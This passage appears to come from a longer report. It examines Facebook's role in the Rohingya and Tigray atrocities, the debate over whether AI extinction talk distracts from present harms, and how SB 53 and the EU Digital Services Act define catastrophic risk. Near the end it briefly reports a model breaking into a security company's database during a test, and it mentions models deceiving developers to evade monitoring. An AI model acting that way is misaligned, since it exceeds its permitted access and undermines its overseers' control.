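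X's algorithm is the main exception, since people's views didn't return to what they had been when it was turned off. But seven weeks is a short time to judge by, and a user can still unfollow an account or change their mind after the next election. None of these studies followed people for more than a few months, so they can't rule out a lasting change in how a generation decides what to believe, though they give no direct evidence of one.

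People can change their minds, but some of what they do because of their opinions can't be undone. A parent may regret refusing a vaccine when it is too late to protect the child, and a mob may kill people over a rumor before learning it was false. The experiments measured ratings, retweets and survey answers. They didn't test whether a feed can start a massacre, because no ethics committee would allow it.

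## Mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia as the hardest case

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The court had never before found a country guilty of genocide, according to ABC News' *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* (2026). Some of the evidence came from Facebook, and the judgment has a subsection on the army's network of pages there. Myanmar and Ethiopia, where a murdered man's son is suing Facebook's owner, Meta, are probably the strongest cases for putting harm from social media feeds in the same class as extinction.

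### The Rohingya in 2017

In August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers shot villagers, burned people in their houses and raped women and girls. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* lists the figures the judges accepted: at least 10,000 dead, about 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, and more than 700,000 refugees in Bangladesh. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission had called the figure of 10,000 deaths conservative. The refugees made up over 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

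*International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the army killed 1.2% of the Rohingya in the country. Killing can be genocide even if most of the group survives, because the legal definition depends on the intent to destroy a group at least in part. Nine judges were convinced that Myanmar had this intent. The other six did not doubt that soldiers had committed serious abuses, but thought the army might instead have meant to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively.

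For many people in Myanmar, the UN mission observed, "Facebook is the Internet". The army took advantage of this. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutors, traces 43 pages to a single network with clear ties to the military. The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes posted the same material within minutes of each other. Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026) reports that 36 of them published over 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017. The pages called the Rohingya "animals" and a threat to Buddhism.

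The judges decided that this campaign, along with discriminatory laws, had created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence". They treated it as circumstantial evidence of the army's intent. But they voted 14 to 1 to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. The posts encouraged hatred and violence, but the judges weren't satisfied that the posts called directly for genocide or that whoever wrote them specifically intended it. The court also has no power to rule on a company's liability, so the judges didn't address whether Meta was to blame.

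### Hosting hatred and amplifying it

The 43 pages prove that the army used Facebook, but not that Facebook amplified its posts. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers, many of whom would have seen its posts even if the feed had listed the newest first. A company that only hosts such posts can still be at fault for leaving them up. In mid-2014 Facebook had one moderator who read Burmese, based in Dublin. One investigation found five such moderators in April 2018, for 18 million users, though the company told US lawmakers in June that it had added dozens over two years.

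Amnesty International makes a stronger charge, that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. One piece of evidence comes from a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech". Before the massacres, Facebook tried to help by giving users in Myanmar the campaign's stickers to put on hateful posts, but activists noticed that the posts then spread further. The algorithm apparently counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, much as an angry correction raises the score of a false story about vaccines. This is an activist's account and isn't backed by measurements, but it is what one would expect from a formula that raises a post's score for every kind of reaction.

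Amplification was better measured in a later case, a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure. Facebook found in 2020 that over 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the software suggests what to watch next, so most viewers hadn't gone looking for him. Facebook had banned Wirathu himself in 2018 (Fortune, 2022). The evidence covers only one video, however, and dates from three years after the massacres.

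The same problem affects much of the rest. Amnesty relies on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, and many of the most damning ones date from 2019 or later. In one from August 2019, a departing employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations helped hate speech flourish. An earlier document, from 2016, states that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. This research predates the killings and produced the 64% figure that Tristan Harris cites, but it concerned political groups in Germany.

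Ranking probably spread hatred of the Rohingya further in 2017 than a neutral ordering would have. The company used the same general ranking method everywhere, and the army's staff timed their posts for peak viewership. Nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

### The war in Tigray

In Ethiopia, war broke out in November 2020 between the government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. A truce stopped the fighting two years later but has since collapsed.

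Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because the government cut off communications and kept most reporters away. In March 2022, while the war was still going on, researchers at Ghent University in Belgium estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 civilians had died. Olusegun Obasanjo, who mediated for the African Union, later said that about 600,000 people had died. Timnit Gebru gives the highest figure, over a million people out of seven million, but she mentioned it in an interview without explaining where it came from. She calls the killing the deadliest genocide of this century, though no international court has ruled on whether it was genocide.

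The killing of Meareg Amare shows more closely than any of these totals how a post can lead to violence. Meareg was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the neighboring Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook users accused him of supporting the rebels. *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that they published details including his university department and home address. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him and told others to hurry. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from work and shot him outside his house.

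His son, Abrham Meareg, is suing Meta in Kenya (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). He filed the case in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. Facebook posts had falsely accused Tekle of being a rebel agent, and he says he can't safely go home. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithm amplified hateful posts throughout the war. Amnesty's 2023 report on Ethiopia reached a similar conclusion and described what happened to both men.

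The timing makes the argument about ranking somewhat stronger for Ethiopia than for Myanmar. In January 2018, after the worst of the killing in Rakhine, Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments and shares. The new formula was in use when war broke out in Tigray. Gathimba writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts in Ethiopia because it didn't want to hurt its scores for meaningful social interactions. If the plaintiffs can prove this, it would show that the company put engagement ahead of safety, which matters more than any general complaint about algorithms.

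Gebru had read about the Rohingya, but she told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that seeing such posts in Tigrinya, her mother tongue, hit her much harder. When she tried to report them, she encountered the attitude that Tigrinya speakers were too few, and brought in too little advertising money, to justify the effort. Her research group, the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), had to start building software for the language before it could analyze what was on the platforms. A filter can't catch a threat in a language it doesn't process, so a small language group can be fully exposed to what the ranking algorithm promotes, with hardly any protection.

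### What armies did without Facebook

Mass violence against the Rohingya began before social media. In 1978 an army operation drove some 200,000 of them into Bangladesh, and a 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless. In 2017 soldiers burned villages on orders from commanders, and it is hard to believe that a different social media feed would have made those commanders call off the operation. In Tigray, the Ghent researchers attributed most of the civilian deaths to hunger and lack of medical care caused by fighting and a government blockade. The government could block food deliveries without the help of an algorithm.

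Posts could still have made things worse in several ways, including by drawing civilians into the killing. The judges found that Myanmar did nothing to hold back local people who joined the soldiers' attacks, and these people had no orders to follow. A false rumor had already started deadly violence in the city of Mandalay in July 2014, when a viral Facebook post blamed two Muslim men for a rape they hadn't committed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook to stop the riots. Of all the episodes in Myanmar, this one shows the most direct link between misinformation and killing, though on a far smaller scale than in 2017.

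Facebook posts could also have won the army public approval. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher cited by Amnesty, thinks it is difficult to tie events in Rakhine to particular posts. But she notes that the public overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force, and that the army and Buddhist nationalists had been campaigning on Facebook since 2012. An army that expects public support has one less reason to hold back, though Myanmar's generals had ruled for decades without much regard for public opinion and may not have needed it.

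*Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation (2024)* argues that most accounts of Myanmar focus too narrowly on insults to the Rohingya. Genocide also depends on what the paper calls "in-group policing", pressure on members of the majority to go along with it. Amnesty describes a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly working with the UN mission. People shared it over 1,000 times, and commenters wanted him dead. The mission reported the post to Facebook repeatedly and found the response "slow and ineffective". During the 2017 violence, an aid worker who had given an interview about Rakhine found a picture of his passport circulating on Facebook with calls to kill him. Within hours the UN told him to leave the country. Such threats silence the people most likely to object, even without mentioning the Rohingya.

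The professor's murder is a more direct case, because would-be killers could learn from the posts whom to look for and where. But he worked at a public university, and someone who wanted to kill a Tigrayan professor could have found him by asking around.

### Why nobody can give the algorithm a share

Researchers once came close to measuring this for radio. During the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the station RTLM urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott could compare them. Amnesty cites an early version of his study, in which killings were 65% to 77% higher in villages that received the station.

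Even so, the station may have caused only a small share of the killing. Suppose that reception raises killings by 70% and that one village in five has it. If a village without reception has 100 killings, one with reception has 170. Five villages then have 570 killings in total, and the radio accounts for 70 of them, or about 12%. The published version of the study, from 2014, put the station's share of the violence at roughly 10%.

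Nothing in Myanmar or Ethiopia is comparable. Facebook didn't give some villages a ranked feed and others a newest-first list. A comparison between places with and without Facebook would mix the algorithm's effect with those of mobile phones, army pages and everything else that people posted. (The experiments on American users can't fill the gap, since an average shift of two degrees in how people feel about the other party says little about who joins a mob.)

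Meta's records could show which posts the algorithm pushed, and to whom. The UN mission asked for data on hate speech in Myanmar and complained that Facebook didn't provide enough. But even complete records would show only how much ranking added to the audience. If ranking doubled the number of people who saw a hateful post, the number of deaths wouldn't necessarily double, or even change, because many of the killers were soldiers under orders. To estimate how many deaths ranking caused, a researcher would also need to know who took part in the violence, what they had seen and what they would have done otherwise.

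The UN mission on Myanmar called the link between hate speech and violence "more than circumstantial" and the role of social media "significant", but gave no number. In a 2018 review commissioned by Facebook, the consultancy BSR said that posts "have been linked to offline violence" but that the relationship was "not fully understood". Amnesty goes furthest, saying that Meta "substantially contributed" to what the Rohingya suffered, but this is a judgment, since nobody has measured the size of Meta's contribution. Meta very probably contributed by hosting the army's campaign and ignoring complaints about it, and probably contributed by amplifying it.

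### Meta's answer

After BSR's review, Facebook admitted that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. It had already taken down the army's 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the massacres began. It also turned off video chaining in Myanmar after the Wirathu investigation. Amnesty International found no sign that it had tried anything similar before the massacres.

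Meta has been less forthcoming about its liability. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that Rohingya refugees sued the company for $150 billion in late 2021. When Amnesty asked what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from spreading hatred, Meta mentioned its large investments since then and said it couldn't discuss the earlier period because of litigation. In a Kenyan case, it argued that the courts had no jurisdiction because the company isn't registered there and, under Facebook's terms of service, disputes go to the United States. The High Court disagreed, because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts when the plaintiffs filed their case. Nearly four years after the filing, the case was due back in court on November 12, 2026 for Meta's objections to new evidence.

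Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners, but some of its Ethiopian partners say it was complacent about the posts they reported. More recently, Human Rights Myanmar monitored over 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, a year after Facebook announced that it was cutting back some moderation. Half of the Facebook posts disappeared during the monitoring, and most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them. Half is better than the 2% of hate speech that Facebook acted on according to one internal document from 2019, though the two figures come from very different samples.

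### Genocide and extinction

Neither case is an extinction-level harm, because neither endangered more than a small part of humanity. Bostrom's grid puts genocide in the "local" row, but that label leaves out how much the Rohingya lost. Although most of them survived, most of those from northern Rakhine have lost their land and live in camps in another country. A threat can be existential for a people, as Whittaker would say, even if some of its members survive.

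These cases also show that AI doesn't have to be intelligent to contribute to a catastrophe. The software behind Facebook's feed in 2017 had no plans and couldn't have written a sentence of propaganda. Anyone who says that only future AI can be catastrophic must either deny that the feed contributed to the killing, which is hard to do given the UN mission's findings, or use "catastrophic" to mean something worse than genocide. People who fear superintelligence can make the narrower claim that only future AI could kill everyone, and Myanmar is not evidence against that. The army's victims were a stateless minority with few weapons, and a feed that helps a strong group attack a weak one doesn't endanger the whole species by doing the same thing on a larger scale.

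The earlier calculation of expected deaths gives a rough way to compare priorities. Preventing 10,000 deaths, the figure for the Rohingya, saves as many people now alive as cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in 820,000. If Hubinger's 10% is anywhere near right, a research program might achieve a much bigger cut. But the comparison leaves out what each remedy costs and how likely it is to work. Facebook could have hired people who read Burmese and switched off a recommendation feature sooner than it did. Even if that had prevented only one death in a hundred, it would have saved 100 lives at a very small cost for a company of its size.

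Myanmar is a considerably stronger warning sign than vaccine rumors because activists repeatedly told Facebook about the danger between 2012 and 2017. Some traveled to its headquarters in California to say that it risked contributing to a genocide. Yet for at least part of that time, Facebook had only one moderator for Burmese. It failed at something much simpler than aligning a superintelligence.

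How far the lesson applies to superintelligence depends on why Facebook ignored the activists. Gebru says it was because the people in danger brought in too little money to matter. If so, the lesson applies mainly to other poor and powerless groups, because a superintelligence that threatened everyone would also threaten the company's executives, shareholders and best customers. But if Facebook ignored the activists because acting on their warnings would have slowed its growth, an AI company in a race has the same reason to ignore its own researchers.

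## Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms

Facebook ignored the warnings about Myanmar years before governments discussed extinction by AI, so talk of extinction can't explain that failure. According to the distraction argument, such talk makes similar neglect worse now by drawing attention, money and lawmakers' time away from problems like amplified misinformation. Evidence can test this causal claim, but people on both sides have mostly asserted their answer.

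### The argument and its four claims

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that stories about existential risk "are not constructive", a claim the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The editorial argued that if people picture AI as an all-powerful machine, countries will race to build it first, making a war fought with AI weapons more likely. It also argued that companies would attract investment and face weaker calls for regulation.

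David Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the value of preventing extinction in a world that stays dangerous, extends the argument to politicians in his blog post *Blog update* (2024). He thinks they talk about future dangers to divert attention from their failure to deal with present ones, and that companies do it to look responsible. He lists distraction, surveillance, delayed technology and inequality among the harms of trying to reduce existential risk, but also says these efforts have important benefits.

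Swoboda and colleagues formalized the argument with two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects, and the second is that anything with these effects distracts from real harms. They asked whether each effect had happened and whether extinction talk had caused it. The table summarizes their answers.

| Supposed effect | Did it happen? | Did extinction talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
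| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates, usually by playing risks down |
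| Companies steer the debate toward future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive told employees that biased images from its Gemini model were "unacceptable" | Doubtful. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from warning regulators, which is a strange way to advertise danger |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The veto suggests not |

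Even if all four effects were real, they might not reduce work on present harms. More investment could fund work on both kinds of risk, and rules for today's systems may make later ones safer. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices conflict. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean up their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless.

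This is a good reply to the claim that extinction talk is a corporate trick, but it leaves much open. A lack of evidence that extinction talk had an effect doesn't show that it had none, and one governor's choices are weak evidence about politicians in general. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's writers, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

The formal version also leaves out the most plausible way for distraction to happen. Richards and colleagues point out that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A newspaper editor might drop a story about vaccine rumors because everyone else is covering superintelligence. This could happen even if no executive wanted it to and investment didn't change.

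### Three experiments on readers

If the argument holds for individuals, people should worry less about bias or misinformation after reading about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

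Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

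Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

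| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they applied a stricter standard. Both figures in the first row of the table and the 0.18 in the second met it. Reading about extinction therefore made people think AI was more capable of ending humanity and, in one study, of doing harm now.

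The drop of 0.42 points in the second study is the only result here that favors the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the stricter standard, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a cutoff of 0.05. The narrow miss is a poor reason to ignore the drop, but its absence from the larger third study is a better one. The third study's margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so a difference between the countries might explain the different results.

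Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about the same, even though existential harms could end humanity. People probably don't use a ten-point scale to compare a biased hiring decision with extinction, so the ratings are weak evidence of which harms they would prioritize.

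In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news coverage. And participants can rate every danger a nine, while a legislature that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

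### Summits, grants and front pages

Distraction in an institution can be measured by the share of attention that present harms get or by the total amount. Suppose a newspaper runs 50 stories about AI a month, 20 of them on present harms. Extinction then becomes big news, and the paper runs 100 a month, 30 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number has risen by half. A critic of extinction talk can cite the lower share, and a defender can cite the higher number. But the distraction argument is about how many stories on present harms the paper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction, which neither figure shows.

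The best example of displacement is probably the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said they did not mean to minimize harms such as misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit also gives more time to global warming than to local air pollution. But a summit's time is fixed, so every extra hour on loss of control was an hour that delegates couldn't spend on misinformation, whether or not other bodies made up for it.

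At least some policymakers kept working on other problems after hearing the extinction warnings. President Biden's executive order on AI came out five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini had warned that October that putting hypothetical harms first would shift "legislative attention" away from existing ones, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive, which is great to see". In Britain, a House of Lords committee warned policymakers against distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted action on cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

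Funding for work on present harms also rose where figures are available. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timeline.

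Given these grants, a sudden collapse in funding seems unlikely. They don't rule out a slower shift, because foundations often decide on grants many months ahead, so some of this money may have been committed before the statement. The groups might also have received even more if extinction had stayed out of the news. A fair test would need to include what donors gave in 2025 and 2026.

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a December 2023 analysis of Google searches. Searches for most critics of the industry and their organizations held steady or rose after extinction became news that spring. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes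 that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because one big news story about AI can prompt both.

Since then the complaint has mostly been about news coverage. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objected that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while today's models already need urgent regulation. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Marcus wrote that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse, and Ball called it an annoying distraction. In November Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, complained that talk of doom was taking all the attention (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

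They may well be right about those weeks, given how widely Coxon's posts spread. But such complaints are impressions, and making them can draw some attention back to present harms. Mollick's warning, for example, put the words "immediate threats" into a headline that might not otherwise have existed.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers' time is limited too, and the data on how they divide it are better. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety (mainly the control of highly capable systems) or ethics (mainly present harms). Of these, about 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both.

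Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected only 16.9% of pairs of researchers from different fields, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is real, but some of Roytburg and Miller's figures make it look wider than it is. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which the pair take as a sign that contact depends on a handful of people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between the fields. More than half of the authors in the network, which includes only people with at least two papers, had used keywords from both fields, so the two camps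 do seem to meet.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how the papers discuss the other field and distinguished four approaches. In "radical confrontation", researchers try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they don't discuss it. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they mention its concerns politely but carry on with their own. In "critical bridging", they work with the other side on a shared problem while being open about disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

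| Way of dealing with the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 32 |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of them were. The public quarrel therefore poorly reflects what most researchers write. The exact counts are uncertain, though. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

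"Disengagement" is also a harsh name for what the model measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but many of the 95% were probably just working on other topics. A paper about how well an image classifier handles blurry photographs, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial bias or extinction.

The two fields share problems, several of which bear on misinformation. Researchers in both study how to stop people from misusing models, including for deepfakes that impersonate someone. They also study how a model reaches its answers, what its training data contain and whether tests of it measure what they are supposed to. The fields overlap most directly on human values, since a method for making a model follow someone's values is of little use until somebody decides whose values it should follow. Technical work on robustness rarely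 connects the two fields, and none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with a model's resistance to attack.

Neither study can show that safety research takes anything from ethics research. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other while both fields grow, and a graduate student who joins a safety lab might otherwise have worked on robots or advertising. Separation could even protect research on present harms, if its donors and conference organizers have no interest in superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding for others to study, though a trade-off would be easiest to see there.

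### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

Some people who fear extinction argue the opposite, that present harms take attention from extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously wouldn't kill everyone, derailed the effort to stop AI from doing so. Others argued in 2025 that political fights over bias had discredited the word "safety" in Washington, so officials who might have listened to a warning about superintelligence dismissed it as more of the same.

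California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. His record fits the charge that present harms take attention from extinction risk better than it fits the reverse. But he said the vetoed bill could burden the state's companies and overlooked dangers from smaller models, and he could have vetoed it for those reasons even if deepfakes had not existed.

A subtler version of the charge is about remedies. Halting the development of more powerful AI for fear of extinction would also prevent some of the misinformation that such AI could produce, whereas someone who worries only about misinformation might be satisfied once a company labels its fakes, and not object if it goes on to build a superintelligence. That is a fair point about new models, but a halt wouldn't change how Facebook ranks posts, so it would be a poor solution to amplified misinformation.

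Hoes and Gilardi's published test covers only whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But one group in their study read only about immediate harms, and they have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether that group became less worried about extinction.

### Whether the worries reinforce each other

Many people reject both charges and think that worrying about one danger from AI makes people more alert to others. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. Brauner and Chan made a similar appeal in 2023. The idea is plausible, because someone who learns that companies can't fully control their chatbots has a reason to worry about both vaccine misinformation and superintelligence.

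The experiments only weakly support the claim that talk of extinction reinforces concern about present harms. The rise in AI's perceived capability to do immediate harm met the stricter standard only in the first study, and the third study found no clear effect when participants used a ten-point scale. It is safer to say that talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms.

There is some better evidence from politics. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay that called other AI risks more urgent than extinction, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had come to think the safety and ethics coalitions had repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries more weight than most because he has no obvious reason to favor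 the other side, but it is still one observer's judgment.

Two causes can share supporters and opponents and still compete for press coverage. Some conservationists, for example, complain that climate change gets all the attention. People who think talk of extinction doesn't distract from present AI harms are therefore wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting people from habitat loss.

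### What survives, and how to test it

The evidence goes against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms, at least when the exposure is brief. Those who claim that companies and politicians use extinction talk to escape regulation haven't supplied the evidence of cause and effect that the claim needs. A narrower claim holds up, that extinction displaces present harms wherever time or space is fixed and someone has to choose, as at the British summit. How often this happens, and whether other institutions make up for it, is unknown.

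Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, gives researchers a way to test whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, because few editors or committee chairs can have planned for it. Researchers could count news stories and hours of legislative hearings on extinction, on present harms and on subjects unrelated to AI in the weeks before and after. Suppose a newspaper ran 20 stories a week on present harms before the resignation and 12 afterward, while its coverage of hospitals and schools held steady. That would be good evidence of distraction. If it still ran 20 stories a week on present harms but fewer on hospitals, stories about extinction would have displaced the hospital coverage instead. The American midterm elections in November would have increased interest in misinformation anyway, so the comparison should include countries that had no election that autumn.

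To test whether talk of extinction diverts money from present harms, researchers would need foundations' full grant records up to 2026. A donor who cuts grants for work on bias to pay for work on superintelligence is diverting money, but a new donor who would otherwise have funded neither is not. To test whether it diverts careers, researchers could ask people entering AI safety what they would have studied otherwise.

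These counts should also record whose harms get attention. The paper that describes the Lords' warning argues that a focus on immediate harms can overlook the global South as easily as a focus on extinction can, and mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya went through before modern chatbots existed. If American newspapers ran twice as many stories about deepfakes of American politicians, the count for present harms would rise, but the added coverage would not help a person trying to report a death threat in Tigrinya.

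## How laws and company safety rules draw the line

A legislature that regulates catastrophic risk has to define it, and a company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities has to decide which abilities are dangerous. Lawmakers and AI companies wrote several definitions between 2022 and 2026, without waiting for researchers to agree on which harms deserve the most attention. These definitions differ widely in how they treat misinformation.

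### California's single incident

In September 2025 the State of California enacted *SB 53*, a law on the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". In that incident the model must also do at least one of these things:

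- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's threshold of fifty people is about one in 160 million of those now alive, far below extinction. Many present harms are large enough to qualify. The killing of the Rohingya by Myanmar's army passed the threshold 200 times over. Facebook's part in it still falls outside the definition, because the law applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which excludes Facebook's ranking software, and because spreading hatred isn't on the list of behaviors.

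The words "single incident" also exclude accumulated harm from models that the law does cover. An unsupervised model that steals $1.04 billion in one theft meets the definition, but one that takes the same amount over a year, in 52 weekly thefts of $20 million, does not, because no single theft comes close to the threshold.

This limit is defensible. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, which is hard to do for a harm with no specific date. Investigators can also trace one attack to one model much more easily than they can trace a decade of growing distrust. Other laws can deal with slower harms, as California's deepfake laws do. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to add up the harm from small incidents. From January 2027, a state department will review each year whether the law covers the right models and companies, though the required review doesn't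 include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

SB 53 also covers deception narrowly. A developer has to report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not when a model deceives a million voters.

Some warning signs of extinction also fall outside the law. Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database during a test that had gone wrong, but nobody died and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. On a plain reading of SB 53, Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-in, although it is more alarming than many accidents that do more damage.

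### Two European meanings of "systemic risk"

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 deals with feeds much more directly. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must regularly assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted from the act in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

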